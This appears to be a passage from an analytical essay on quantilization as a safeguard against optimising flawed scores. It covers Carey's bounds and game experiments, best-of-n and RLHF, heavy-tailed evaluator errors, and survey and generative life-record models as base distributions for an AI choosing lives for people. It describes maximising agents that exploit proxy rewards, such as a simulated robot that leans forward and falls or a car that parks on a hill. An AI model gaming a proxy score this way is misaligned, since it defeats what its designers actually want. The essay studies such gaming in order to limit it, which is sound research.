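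The guarantee may be much smaller if lives have hidden benefits. With bell-curve scores, a k of 0.01 and no hidden benefits, the best q is about 0.026 and the guaranteed value is 1.94. With hidden benefits of up to a tenth of a standard deviation, the best q is about 0.20 and the guaranteed value falls to 0.95. With hidden benefits of up to one standard deviation, the best q is about 0.82 and the guaranteed value is 0.09, hardly better than copying ordinary life.

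This happens for the reason Taylor worried about, which is that when benefits and harms cancel out, a quantilizer could lose the benefits and keep the harms. An evaluator that leaves out friendship will probably underrate some lives by well over a tenth of a standard deviation, so the larger ceiling looks more realistic. To get a guarantee, operators would then have to keep most of the base distribution.

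Quantilizing is the wrong choice if hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit does not. Every life that the quantilizer keeps might carry the full hidden harm, while enormous benefits in a few discarded lives offset that harm in the average. The quantilizer would then give up some of the score without avoiding any of the harm. Carey proves that the best guarantee comes either from maximising, which secures the top score minus the largest possible harm, or from copying.

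Among a million lives with bell-curve scores, the best is nearly five standard deviations above the mean. If a life's hidden harm is at most one standard deviation, a maximiser is guaranteed a score of nearly 4, and a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 only 0.755. If the hidden harm can reach ten standard deviations, the maximiser's guarantee falls to about −5, which is worse than the −0.01 guaranteed by copying. The sedated man's life looks like an example of the second case, since it has hardly anything left that makes a life worth living.

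As the previous section mentioned, if there is no limit on harm or benefit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other rule picks some life more often than people live it and another less often. All the harm could be in the first life and all the benefit in the second.

### Three games

Carey then tested quantilizers in three games whose scores are poor guides to what the designer wants. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible, but the score rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. A maximiser stays on the hill without crossing the line. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay upright and move forward, but the score rewards leaning forward at the ankle. A maximiser leans forward and falls over. Video Pinball uses the game's own score, but the designer objects to a trick in which the player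 traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely.

The base distributions were recordings of human play: 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. The quantilizer ranks these recordings by score, keeps the top fraction q and trains a neural network to imitate those. Carey compared it with a network that imitates all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximises the score. He gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5 in his description of the methods, but lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 in the caption to the results. The caption is probably right, since he also mentions 0.01 when discussing the results.

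The maximisers got high scores but played badly by the designer's standard, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. The quantilizers clearly beat plain copying only in Hopper, with a q of 0.01. Larger fractions gave no substantial improvement over copying in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. According to the paper's abstract, quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximisers but mostly not for the copying agent.

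The quantilizer did best in Hopper, although the theory would have predicted success in Video Pinball. Only Video Pinball has a ceiling on hidden value, because the designer's objection to the trick can lower a player's worth but never raise it. In Hopper and Mountain Car, hidden value can raise or lower a player's worth, so the quantilizer has no guarantee.

Part of the explanation may be that leaning forward was correlated with good hopping among the human players. A quantilizer that kept the runs with the most lean therefore also kept better runs, even though a machine that only leans falls over. A quantilizer's guarantee limits how bad the worst case can be, but selection improves on copying only if the score ranks ordinary cases roughly correctly. Similarly, an evaluator that gives credit for smiling could be useful for ranking ordinary lives.

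Another likely factor is the small number of recordings. The top 1% contains about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games of pinball may not play like any of the people who played them. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to the exact distribution of top-scoring recordings, which the trained network only approximates. This should be less of a problem with lives if there are enough records (the top 1% of 100,000 people is 1,000 people), but it would recur if an AI learned to generate lives from a small top fraction.

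### Taking the best of several draws

Developers of language models face a similar choice about how strongly to optimize a score. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead retrains the first model so that high-scoring answers become more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats these methods as applying the same preferences at different stages, best-of-n after training and RLHF during it.

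The earlier example of 49 good, 49 middling and 2 hollow lives comes from this paper, where the cases are answers from a language model. The average true worth of the hundred answers is 0.743. The score is 60% true worth and 40% a spurious feature, which the hollow answers have in full. It is a good score by most standards, with a correlation of 0.88 with true worth. A quantilizer does best with a q of 0.51, when it keeps all the good and hollow answers and drops the middling ones, which raises the average true worth to 0.88.

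Best-of-n has the same limit on risk as a quantilizer with a q of 1/n. In this example the two rules compare as follows:

| Limit on how much likelier a case can become | Best of n: hollow share | Best of n: average worth | Quantilizer: average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 4× | 8% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 10× | 18% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 20× | 33% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 50× | 64% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
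| 100× | 87% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

As selection gets stronger, both rules first do better than a random pick and then do worse. Best-of-n gains less from mild selection but deteriorates more slowly. It can return a hollow case only if one turns up among the n draws, and with 50 draws there is a 36% chance that none does. A quantilizer with a q of 0.02 picks a hollow case every time. Operators who are unsure how strongly to select might therefore prefer best-of-n, which is simpler, despite its slightly lower peak.

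The paper's idealised form of RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. At its best setting in this example, it averages about 0.86, between the other two. With stronger optimisation, its average also falls towards 0.40.

The three methods respond differently, however, to a very large error. If the evaluator gave the hollow cases 1.0 instead of 0.64, the quantilizer and best-of-n would behave exactly as before, because the ranking would be the same. RLHF, at the setting that previously worked best, would produce hollow answers more than 99% of the time, because it responds to the size of the score. If the evaluator of lives sometimes makes huge mistakes, a method that uses only the ranking is much safer.

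The paper favours selecting after training if objectives are likely to change, since developers can then apply a new objective to the same base model. It favours RLHF if drawing many candidates for every answer is too slow or expensive. Speed matters much less for a decision about how somebody will live. If the operators found a fault in the evaluator, they could also rescore the lives they had already drawn.

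### Rare, very large errors

Using only the ranking limits the damage from a huge error in a life's score, but such an error still puts that life at the top of the list. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on the tails of errors concern this kind of selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes this line of work as keeping the cases whose scores fall in some top fraction, as a quantilizer does, and studying what happens as that fraction shrinks towards zero.

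Selection is benign when true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, the score and the true value eventually stop being correlated among the selected cases, and further selection is useless. With a heavier tail still, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm. In the worst cases, the average true value falls without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they don't show how any actual evaluator would behave.

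Stricter selection can stop helping when some scores are wrong. Suppose a clerical error gives one record in a thousand the highest possible score, whatever the person's life was like, and all other scores are correct and follow a bell curve. The average true value is then 1.74 standard deviations above the mean in the top 10%, almost the same as without the errors, and 2.43 in the top 1%. In the top 0.2%, half the records are errors and the average falls to 1.68. In the top 0.1%, every record is an error and the average is zero, no better than a random life. If the errors happened mostly to people in hospital or prison, that last average would be below zero.

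None of this breaks the 1/q bound. Errors still make up at most 0.001/q of the selected records, and an average that falls without limit is compatible with a bound that loosens without limit as q shrinks. The tail does affect how close the worst case comes to the bound. The table assumes the worst possible evaluator, one that ranks the most harmful lives highest, and shows how many times the ordinary average the hidden harm can reach:

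| Distribution of hidden harm | Top 10% kept | Top 1% kept | Share of all harm in the worst thousandth of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail (exponential) | 3.3× | 5.6× | 0.8% |
| Heavy tail (Pareto, exponent 1.5) | 4.6× | 22× | 10% |
| Very heavy tail (Pareto, exponent 1.1) | 8.1× | 66× | 53% |
| The 1/q bound | 10× | 100× | |

If hidden harm is spread fairly evenly across lives, with a thin tail, the 1/q bound is far too pessimistic, and operators could select quite strongly even with a terrible evaluator. The bound is close to what could happen if a few lives contain most of the harm, much as a few people can own a large part of all wealth under a Pareto distribution, a common model of wealth.

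The bound's inputs are hardest to measure in the cases where the bound matters most. With the very heavy tail, more than half of all the harm comes from one life in a thousand. A random sample of 300 ordinary lives would miss all of these lives about three times in four. When it did, operators who relied on it would probably estimate the average harm at less than half its true value.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find in advance the point where optimising a flawed score starts to do harm, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. It concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation that doesn't depend on knowing this point. Keeping a fixed fraction q is such a limit, but whether a value chosen from a modest sample is safe depends on rare harms that are probably absent from the sample. Operators who suspect a heavy tail should therefore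 keep a larger fraction of lives than they would choose from the sample alone.

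## Surveyed lives: ranking real people by reported life satisfaction

The easiest base distribution to obtain is one that pollsters already collect. Every year the Gallup World Poll interviews about 1,000 people in each of some 140 countries and asks them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. An AI could treat these respondents as the base distribution and their answers as the evaluator. It would keep the people on the highest rungs, pick one at random, and use what the survey recorded about that person as the plan for somebody else's life.

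This pool contains only real lives, each scored by the person living it. Researchers have published enough about the survey answers to put rough numbers into the 1/q bound.

### The world on a ladder

*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest national averages, for 2023 to 2025, which range from 1.446 in Afghanistan to 7.764 in Finland. Quantilizing over individual lives also requires data on how people differ, and *Study Helliwell et al. (2016)*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists a world mean of 5.35 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Before the pandemic, over a sixth of adults put themselves on rung 3 or below, and over a sixth on rung 8 or above.

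Gallup interviews roughly as many people in Iceland as in India, so an AI that drew from the raw list of respondents would copy Icelandic lives about as often as Indian ones, although India has thousands of times as many people. Weighting by population changes the results. Gallup calls people "thriving" if they rate their present life at 7 or more and expect at least 8 in five years. According to Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*, 33% of people in the median country were thriving in 2024, but only 28% of adults worldwide were thriving when countries are weighted by population. The figures below give each adult equal weight.

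Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* classes 29% of people as "thriving", about 60% as "struggling" and 12% as "suffering". People in the suffering group rate both their present and their future lives at 4 or below out of 10. The 12% is one possible value for the catastrophe rate p, but a life rated 4 by someone who expects no better is not obviously a catastrophe.

### How many lives are not worth living?

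A more natural definition of catastrophe is a life not worth living. To count such lives, the operators need to know the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One commentator guessed 2.5 out of 10 and estimated that about 11% of the world's people fall below it. *Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo, 2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's tentative suggestion of "something like 10 percent".

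If 2.5 is the right neutral point, the 11% figure is roughly correct. A bell curve with the mean and standard deviation above puts 10% of people below 2.5. Grilo's model of answers worldwide puts about 19% there, but its standard deviation of 2.62 is larger than the measured one, so it puts too many people at the extremes. Grilo used a neutral point of 0.949 and got 6.37% below it.

The 2.5 is much harder to check. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Most of the samples are tiny, and several of the surveys are unpublished. The table shows six of the estimates, with the share of people who would fall below each one on the same bell curve.

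| What the survey asked about | Neutral point | Share of people below (p) | Limit on risk at q = 0.5 | Limit on risk at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying (Ghana and Kenya) | 0.56 | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| When life is no longer worth living (UK) | 1.26 | 3% | 7% | 34% |
| Trading length of life for quality (UK) | 2.00 | 7% | 13% | 67% |
| Policies that save people from non-existence (Brazil, China, UK) | 2.54 | 10% | 21% | none |
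| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied (UK) | 5.30 | 49% | 98% | none |
| The minimum acceptable for living another year (probably UK) | 6.05 | 62% | none | none |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the question is worded. The estimates of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same pilot survey in the same country. Questions about death or about a life worth living produce lower answers than questions about neutrality.

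Philosophy doesn't settle where the neutral point is either. As Dupret and Plant point out, 5 seems principled because it is the middle of the scale, but it implies that extending the lives of a great many people would be bad for them. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. Any number in between avoids both problems but has no theory behind it. They suggest that the right number may depend on what wellbeing is. A hedonist would choose the point where someone is on average neither happy nor unhappy, while someone who thinks wellbeing is life satisfaction could let people set the point for themselves.

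Uncertainty about the neutral point is a serious problem for a charity that must choose between saving lives and improving them. In Dupret and Plant's example, thirty more years at 7 out of 10 are worth two and a half times as much with a neutral point of 2 as with one of 5. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it would pick the same lives wherever the neutral point was, and the dispute affects only what the operators can promise.

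If 11% of lives in the base distribution aren't worth living (p = 0.11) and the quantilizer keeps 10% of the distribution (q = 0.1), the bound p/q is 1.1, so every selected life could be one that isn't worth living. Lowering the bound to one in four would require keeping 44% of the distribution.

### Bad lives that score well

That conclusion is far too pessimistic. The bound allows for an evaluator that ranks all the worst lives first, but here the operators counted lives as bad if they scored below 2.5, and the evaluator ranks lives by that same score. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth will therefore never pick any of the lives they counted as bad.

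The danger comes from people who answer 9 or 10 even though their lives are bad by some better standard than their own answer. Suppose that a share p = 11% of lives are bad and that the evaluator wrongly ranks a share m of these at the top. These hidden bad lives make up mp of the base distribution. At worst, all of them land in the fraction q that the quantilizer keeps, so the risk of drawing one is at most mp/q. If m is 0.05, hidden bad lives are 0.55% of all lives and at most 5.5% of the top tenth, which is half the 11% rate among all lives.

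The risk is certain to stay at or below the ordinary rate p only if q is at least m. An operator who thinks that one bad life in twenty could pass for an excellent one should therefore keep at least the top twentieth. This rule doesn't depend on p, so the operator can use it without deciding where the neutral point lies, provided the estimate of m holds for any reasonable definition of a bad life.

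Estimating m requires a second rating of each life. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey in 22 countries, provides a rough one because it asked the same people both the ladder question and how satisfied they were with life as a whole. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.56 between individuals' answers to the two questions. If the answers differed only by normally distributed noise, fewer than one in 200 of the people in the bottom 11% on one question would be in the top 10% on the other.

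In some countries the real answers are very different from that. Among Tanzanians who put themselves on rung 0 of the ladder, the most common satisfaction score was also 0, but nearly half as many gave a 10. Kenyan answers were similar. If everyone on the bottom rung had answered either 0 or 10, m would be nearly a third, and the limit on risk in the top tenth would be about 36%. Some people gave other answers, so the true value of m is lower, but it is still far above 0.05 unless those answers were very common.

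It's hard to believe that so many people are on the worst possible rung and also completely satisfied. The study suggests that some respondents may be answering almost at random. In that case, their answers are weak evidence about their lives, and one of them who answers 10 is about as likely to have a bad life as an average one. In Japan, Argentina and the English-speaking countries, people mostly gave the same or similar answers to both questions.

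The operators could require a high answer to both questions. This would remove every Tanzanian who answered 0 to one and 10 to the other, but it would also shrink the pool. It would not remove people who falsely give high answers to both, such as those too frightened to complain to a stranger.

### A rarer catastrophe

The operators could also define catastrophe more narrowly, as something like a life in captivity or constant torment. No good worldwide count of such lives exists, but suppose they are one in a thousand. The table compares this definition with the broader one, first when the evaluator may put every catastrophic life at the top, and then when it puts only one in twenty of them there.

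| Share of lives kept (q) | Not worth living (p = 0.11), any ranking | Not worth living, m = 0.05 | Rare catastrophe (p = 0.001), any ranking | Rare catastrophe, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | no limit | 5.5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 5% | no limit | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | no limit | 55% | 10% | 0.5% |

With the narrower definition, the original bound is useful again at q = 0.1, even against the worst possible evaluator. But it doesn't cover the many lives that are merely not worth living, because the operators no longer count them.

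A narrow catastrophe may also be easier to hide. A woman kept as a family's unpaid servant may have to answer the pollster in front of her employer. If half of such people gave a high score, m would be 0.5 and the limit in the top tenth would be one in 200, ten times the figure in the table.

*What is a neutral life like?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that surveys probably miss people in the last months of life and people too ill to answer. This partly helps a quantilizer, since the AI can't copy somebody who isn't in the pool. But a survey records people's answers on one day, and the AI is choosing a whole life. A man who answers 9 at age 40 may spend his last year in terrible pain. If his answer at 40 is unrelated to how he dies, selecting for high answers doesn't change the risk of such a death, and the risk doesn't appear in his record. Surveys that follow the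 same people for decades would show more of this.

The bottom rung also hides differences in how bad lives are. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that scales from 0 to 10 implicitly limit how much more intense one experience can be than another, when the real range may be vast. Rung 0 could then include both a dreary life and a life of torture. A quantilizer discards the whole rung, so these differences matter little for the ranking. But operators who estimated the average hidden harm from the scores could be wrong by a large factor, because a few of the people who answered at random might have the worst lives of all.

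### Who answers ten?

Many adults tie at the top of the scale, which limits how selective the AI can be. Before the pandemic, the happiest tenth of adults had an average score of 9.2. With whole-number answers, that average requires between 2% and 6% of all adults to have answered 10. A mix of 4% tens, 4% nines and 9% eights would fit the published figures. With that mix, lowering q below 0.04 gains nothing, because the top 4% all have the same score.

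Many tens are also rounded-up eights and nines. In some countries, people strongly prefer the answers 0, 5 and 10 and seldom use the numbers in between. Suppose half the world rounded to the nearest of these, and lives in both halves followed the mix above. In the half that rounds, all 17% who would otherwise say 8 or more would say 10, compared with 4% in the other half. About four-fifths of the world's tens would then come from people who round, and more than 60% of all tens would be lives that a more exact respondent would call an 8 or a 9. This does little harm to the person who receives such a life, but the AI would be copying habits of answering as well as good lives.

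Which countries the AI copied would depend on the survey question. In Egypt, the most likely satisfaction score was 10 whatever ladder score people gave, and 14% of respondents answered 5 for the ladder and 10 for satisfaction. On average, Egyptians' satisfaction scores were 2.7 points above their ladder scores. Egypt ranked near the top of the 22 countries on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, so a quantilizer would choose Egyptian lives much more often if it used the satisfaction question. Even with identical wording, African respondents to the World Values Survey rated their satisfaction 1.8 points higher on average than African respondents to Gallup's survey.

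The AI could rank people only against others in their own country, which would remove the effect of national differences in how people answer surveys. But this would also treat the top tenth of Afghans as equal to the top tenth of Finns, and differences in answering style surely don't explain the whole gap of more than six points between those countries.

There is also good evidence that the scores measure something real. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* finds that circumstances such as marriage, unemployment and exercise have similar links with both questions, even in countries like Egypt where the averages disagree. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) reports that, across about 700,000 observations, people's numerical ratings of their feelings predict their later actions, and that the relationship is nearly linear. Both results concern averages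 over many people, though, in which random errors largely cancel. A quantilizer picks one person from the top of the scale, where errors are more likely to have raised people's scores.

### Cutting off the top

Discarding the highest scorers makes sense when the operators suspect that hidden harm is concentrated among them, and survey answers give a reason to suspect this. A person who rounds, or who carelessly answers 0, 5 or 10, will never say 9. A 9 therefore comes from someone using the scale more finely, and may be better evidence of a good life than a 10.

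Suppose the AI would otherwise keep everyone who answers 8 or more, about 17% of people. If hidden bad lives are 0.55% of the population, as before, they make up at most 3.2% of this group. Dropping people who answer 10 leaves 13% of the population and lowers the average score from about 8.7 to 8.3. If all the hidden bad lives were among the tens, the risk would fall to zero. If they were all among the eights and nines, it would rise to 4.2%, because the same number of bad lives would be in a smaller group. If they were spread evenly, the risk would stay the same.

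So trimming could lose one percentage point or avoid losing three, and the Tanzanian answers suggest that the second is more likely there. In Japan, where few people contradict themselves, the operators would have less reason to trim. Wherever they have a second question, they should use it instead of trimming, since it removes the doubtful tens and keeps the rest.

Another reason to avoid the top is that the most satisfied people may not be living the best lives. The psychologists Oishi, Diener and Lucas reported in 2007 that the happiest people did best in close relationships and voluntary work, while people slightly below them did best in income, education and political participation. This is a weaker argument for trimming, because someone who values friendship more than income would see the same finding as a reason to keep the people who reported a ten, and anyone who wanted the other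 goods could have the evaluator score them directly.

### Predicting the answer instead of asking

An AI that plans a life for someone has to predict how satisfied that person will be with it, and so far language models do this badly. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the 64-country comparison described earlier. The four models' predictions differed from people's actual scores by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, and a linear regression's differed by 1.37. The largest gap between a model and the regression, 0.43 points, is comparable to the effect of losing a job or getting married. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers fitted the regression to survey answers, while the models relied on their general training.

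When q is 0.1, the models' large errors on the least satisfied people matter little, as long as the AI still discards those people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found a second rise in error among people who answered about 10. This matters much more, because those are the lives the quantilizer is supposed to find.

The models also missed most of the differences between countries. Among people with similar incomes, health and jobs, reported satisfaction across countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They underestimated the satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians and rated lives in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average. A quantilizer that relied on these predictions would choose too many lives from some of the least satisfied countries. Some of the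 variation the models missed may come from national habits in answering survey questions, which an evaluator should ignore, but the researchers argue that the differences are genuine because they persist across repeated surveys.

The researchers tried to correct one of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by telling it that average satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Its predictions for four African countries moved closer to the real answers but didn't reach them, and its predictions for countries that the statement hadn't mentioned changed too. The researchers concluded that language models are not a valid or ethical substitute for asking people.

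The models tested earlier were small, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That is encouraging for an evaluator that has to judge a life from a description, but the bar is fairly low because people disagree a good deal about which life they would want. The result also gives little evidence about whether the model would do as well in Ethiopia, where the earlier models made some of their worst mistakes.

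## Recorded lives: models trained on registers, panels and health records

Unlike a single survey interview, official registers follow people for many years, through reports from employers, pension funds and hospitals. Several research groups have trained models on these reports. Some of the models can generate new records, so an AI could use them as its base distribution. Quantilizing would be a new use for these models, which the groups built to study and predict how lives go.

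### How a life becomes a sequence

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) presents life2vec, a model trained on Danish national registers. The registers contain a dated entry for every taxable payment a resident receives and every contact with a hospital. The model treats these entries as a text.

The conversion starts with one entry, such as a wage payment to a clerk who does archiving and copying. Each attribute of the entry becomes a token, the model's equivalent of a word. The clerk's occupation becomes POS_9210 and her pay becomes one of 100 income levels. If she goes to hospital, her diagnosis becomes one of 704 categories. The tokens from one entry form a sentence, which has three to seven tokens for work and two or three for illness. The program adds her age and the number of days since 1 January 2008, then puts her sentences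 in date order. An opening sentence gives her sex, her month and year of birth, and whether she comes from Denmark or elsewhere. If the text is longer than 2,560 tokens, the program drops the earliest events.

During training, the model learns to predict hidden tokens and to identify whether events are in the right order. The training didn't specify what the income tokens meant, but the model arranged all 100 levels from lowest to highest.

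The journal version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024), uses a model called life2vec to predict which people aged 35 to 65 will die within four years. The model scores 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, 11% better than the best alternative. It also predicted how 9,794 people answered personality questions, including whether they feel cheerful and optimistic on most days. An evaluator could use such predictions to score a life from its record, but on the question about cheerfulness and optimism, life2vec was not significantly better than a simpler neural network.

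The records cover eight years for 3,252,086 people. Savcisens and colleagues kept only people aged 25 to 65 who were alive and living in Denmark at the end of 2015 and had at least 12 income records that year. Nobody in the data therefore died or left the country for good during those eight years.

### Working lives

life2vec can fill gaps in a record and make predictions from it, but it can't write a new one. Cabezas and Montorsi (2025), in *Life Sequence Transformer*, built a model that can. It writes a life one token at a time, each depending on those before it, as a chatbot writes a sentence. They trained it on a one-in-fifteen sample from Italy's social security administration, for the years 1990 to 2015. Of about 4 million people in the sample, 1,652,877 had records complete enough to use.

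Their invented example is the record of a woman born in central Italy in January 1942. In 1990 she works full time all year, at the 20th of 100 income levels. Her record for 1991 is blank. In 1992 she has a job in another province at level 22. At 60 she stops work partway through the year and starts drawing a pension. In the blank year she might have cared for her mother, worked for cash or been seriously ill, and the record would look the same.

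The model predicts the next token correctly 62% of the time given only a person's background, and 70% given ten years of history as well. It also reproduces some well-known patterns. In a sample of 631 Italian mothers, having a first child reduced earnings by about 25% over the first few years, compared with 23% in the generated careers. Over ten years, the loss was 11% in the real careers and 13% in the generated ones.

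The model did worse with a rare benefit. Until 2017, Italians who lost their jobs when a firm closed could receive it for up to 12 months if they were under 40, and up to 24 months if they were older. Among people within a year of 40, the older ones stayed on the benefit 4.2 months longer in reality, but only 0.2 months longer in the generated lives. Cabezas and Montorsi suggest that the model had too few examples, since fewer than 1% of the sequences include this benefit. That is a bad sign for a quantilizer, because its guarantee is mostly about events much rarer than that.

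The administration's data leave out about 3.5 million public employees, most of them in schools and hospitals, as well as anyone working in the shadow economy. The schoolteacher's life that the AI picked in an earlier example is therefore very unlikely to have come from this model.

### Medical lives

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model for illness, Delphi-2M, trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A sampled life lists diagnoses with the age at which each first occurred, such as asthma at 9, depression at 31 and high blood pressure at 58, followed by death at 77.

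To sample a life from birth, the program starts with only a sex. The model gives a daily rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. The program draws a random waiting time from each rate, adds whichever event comes first to the record, and computes new rates. It can also start from a real person's history. Shmatko and colleagues did this for more than 63,000 participants, using their records up to age 60. The generated people had most diseases at about the right rates at ages 70 to 75.

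The model was much less successful at predicting what would happen to each person. It got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and under 14% twenty years later, compared with 12–13% from age and sex alone. Illness is partly a matter of luck, so even a perfect sampler would usually draw a different future from the one that occurred. Quantilizing requires the generated lives to be right as a population, so the low individual accuracy doesn't count against the model as a base distribution.

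There is some evidence that the model's generated lives resemble real ones. A second copy of the model, trained only on generated lives, predicted real people's diseases almost as well as the original. The original also worked on the records of 1.93 million Danes without retraining. Its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test, where guessing would score 0.5.

UK Biobank participants are whiter, richer and better educated than other Britons. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so none of them died young. The model also learned some patterns that came from how the data were collected. Hospital records were available for only some participants, and for diseases that only hospitals record, the model predicts rates about ten times higher in people who already have another hospital record. An evaluator that prefers few diagnoses would therefore favour people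 whose hospital records are missing from the Biobank.

### Whole life courses

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) described the lives of 65,606 members of a German household panel, which ran from 1984 to 2020, as a series of events written in words, such as starting a job as a mechanical engineer at 24. They then trained an existing language model on these descriptions. The 20 types of event cover education, work, military service, relationships, children, diagnoses and death. The record also gives yearly figures for income, job prestige, and satisfaction with life and health, so it contains the score that a quantilizer over survey respondents would use.

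In the main test of realism, the model was given the first part of a life and generated the rest, which lasted 23 years on average. The types of event in the generated and real versions overlapped by an average of 0.627, where 1 is a perfect match. Turning one sequence into the other took about eight changes, compared with 19 for the best competing model. But this test, like the one of Delphi's individual predictions, measures how well the model predicts one person's future, not whether it produces the right range of futures.

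Liu and colleagues had the model always write the most likely next token, so the same beginning leads to the same life every time and a quantilizer would have nothing to rank. Operators could instead have it choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, but the researchers warn that they have not calibrated its uncertainty, and language models tend to produce people who are too much alike.

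The panel data contain nothing about moving house or trouble with the law. They also include some retirements that may never have happened, because the researchers assigned retirement at 67 to everyone with no early retirement on record. The model overestimates satisfaction in the years around a diagnosis. If it doesn't also overestimate healthy people's satisfaction, an evaluator that used its predictions would rank sick people too high.

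### Why not copy real records?

Operators could avoid all these modelling problems by drawing from the real records. If the records are a random sample of the population, a draw from them is a draw from the base distribution, and the 1/q bound holds without adjustment. With 65,606 German lives and a q of 0.01, the AI would still have 656 to choose from.

Most people the AI plans for have already lived part of their lives. A newborn could receive a whole recorded life, although one that began decades ago. A woman of 34 with a degree, a divorce and two children needs a continuation that fits, so the AI would have to find people in the records whose lives had gone the same way so far. Liu and colleagues found that by their eighth event, 96% of people in the panel have a sequence that nobody else shares, and by their tenth, 99.8% do. These figures compare only the types of event, not ages or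 other details. Operators could accept looser matches, but they would then be guessing which differences matter, and a model makes such guesses more systematically.

Matching a person's past also changes p, because the relevant catastrophe rate is then the one among people with similar histories, which can be far above the average. For one Biobank participant, earlier digestive illnesses raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. If a catastrophe happens to one person in a thousand but is 19 times as likely for someone with a particular history, the limit at q = 0.1 is 19% for that person instead of 1%.

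Access is another obstacle. The rules for the Danish data forbid automated decisions about individuals, including those made with models such as life2vec, and only researchers can use the German panel.

### What model error does to the bound

An AI that draws from a fitted model has a weaker guarantee. The model error, ε, is the largest difference between the probability the model assigns to any set of lives and that set's true probability. Catastrophic lives have a true probability of p, so the model assigns them at most p + ε. Quantilizing can multiply this by at most 1/q, so the catastrophe rate is at most (p + ε)/q.

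Operators need an estimate of p to use this limit. Suppose they search the 65,606 German records for some catastrophe and find no cases. If the true rate is p, a random sample of n lives contains no catastrophe with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So the operators can be 95% confident that p is below 0.0046%, which would limit the risk to 0.46% at q = 0.01 if the model were perfect. The table shows what happens when the model is imperfect.

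| Model error (ε) | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% | none |
| 1% | 10% | none | none |

A model error of 1% is enough to make the guarantee at q = 0.01 worthless, however rare catastrophes are in real life. Searching more real lives doesn't help much. If the operators searched all 3.25 million Danish records and again found no catastrophe, their limit on p would be about fifty times lower, but with a model error of 0.1%, the limit on risk at q = 0.01 would only fall from 10.5% to 10.0%.

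This is a worst case, in which all of the model's error is extra catastrophes and the evaluator ranks them first. But an evaluator could plausibly rank a model's mistakes first, because they include lives that nobody could live but that would score very well, such as one with a senior manager's income, no working hours and no illness until 90. If 1% of the generated lives were like this, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 might pick nothing else. The AI would then try to give somebody an impossible life, and we could not tell from ordinary lives what would happen when it tried.

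Operators don't need to know the model error ε to deal with catastrophes that show in the record. They can generate a million lives, count the catastrophes and divide the rate by q to bound the rate after selection, or they can discard the lives that contain one. The error matters for harms they can't recognise. In real lives, such harms would be no more common than usual before selection, but the model's mistakes may add harms to generated lives.

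### Measuring the model's error

Operators can measure ε by training a second model to tell real records from generated ones. If half the records are real, the best possible detector has an accuracy of 50% plus half of ε, or 50.5% when ε is 1%. If a detector does better than that, ε is larger than 1%.

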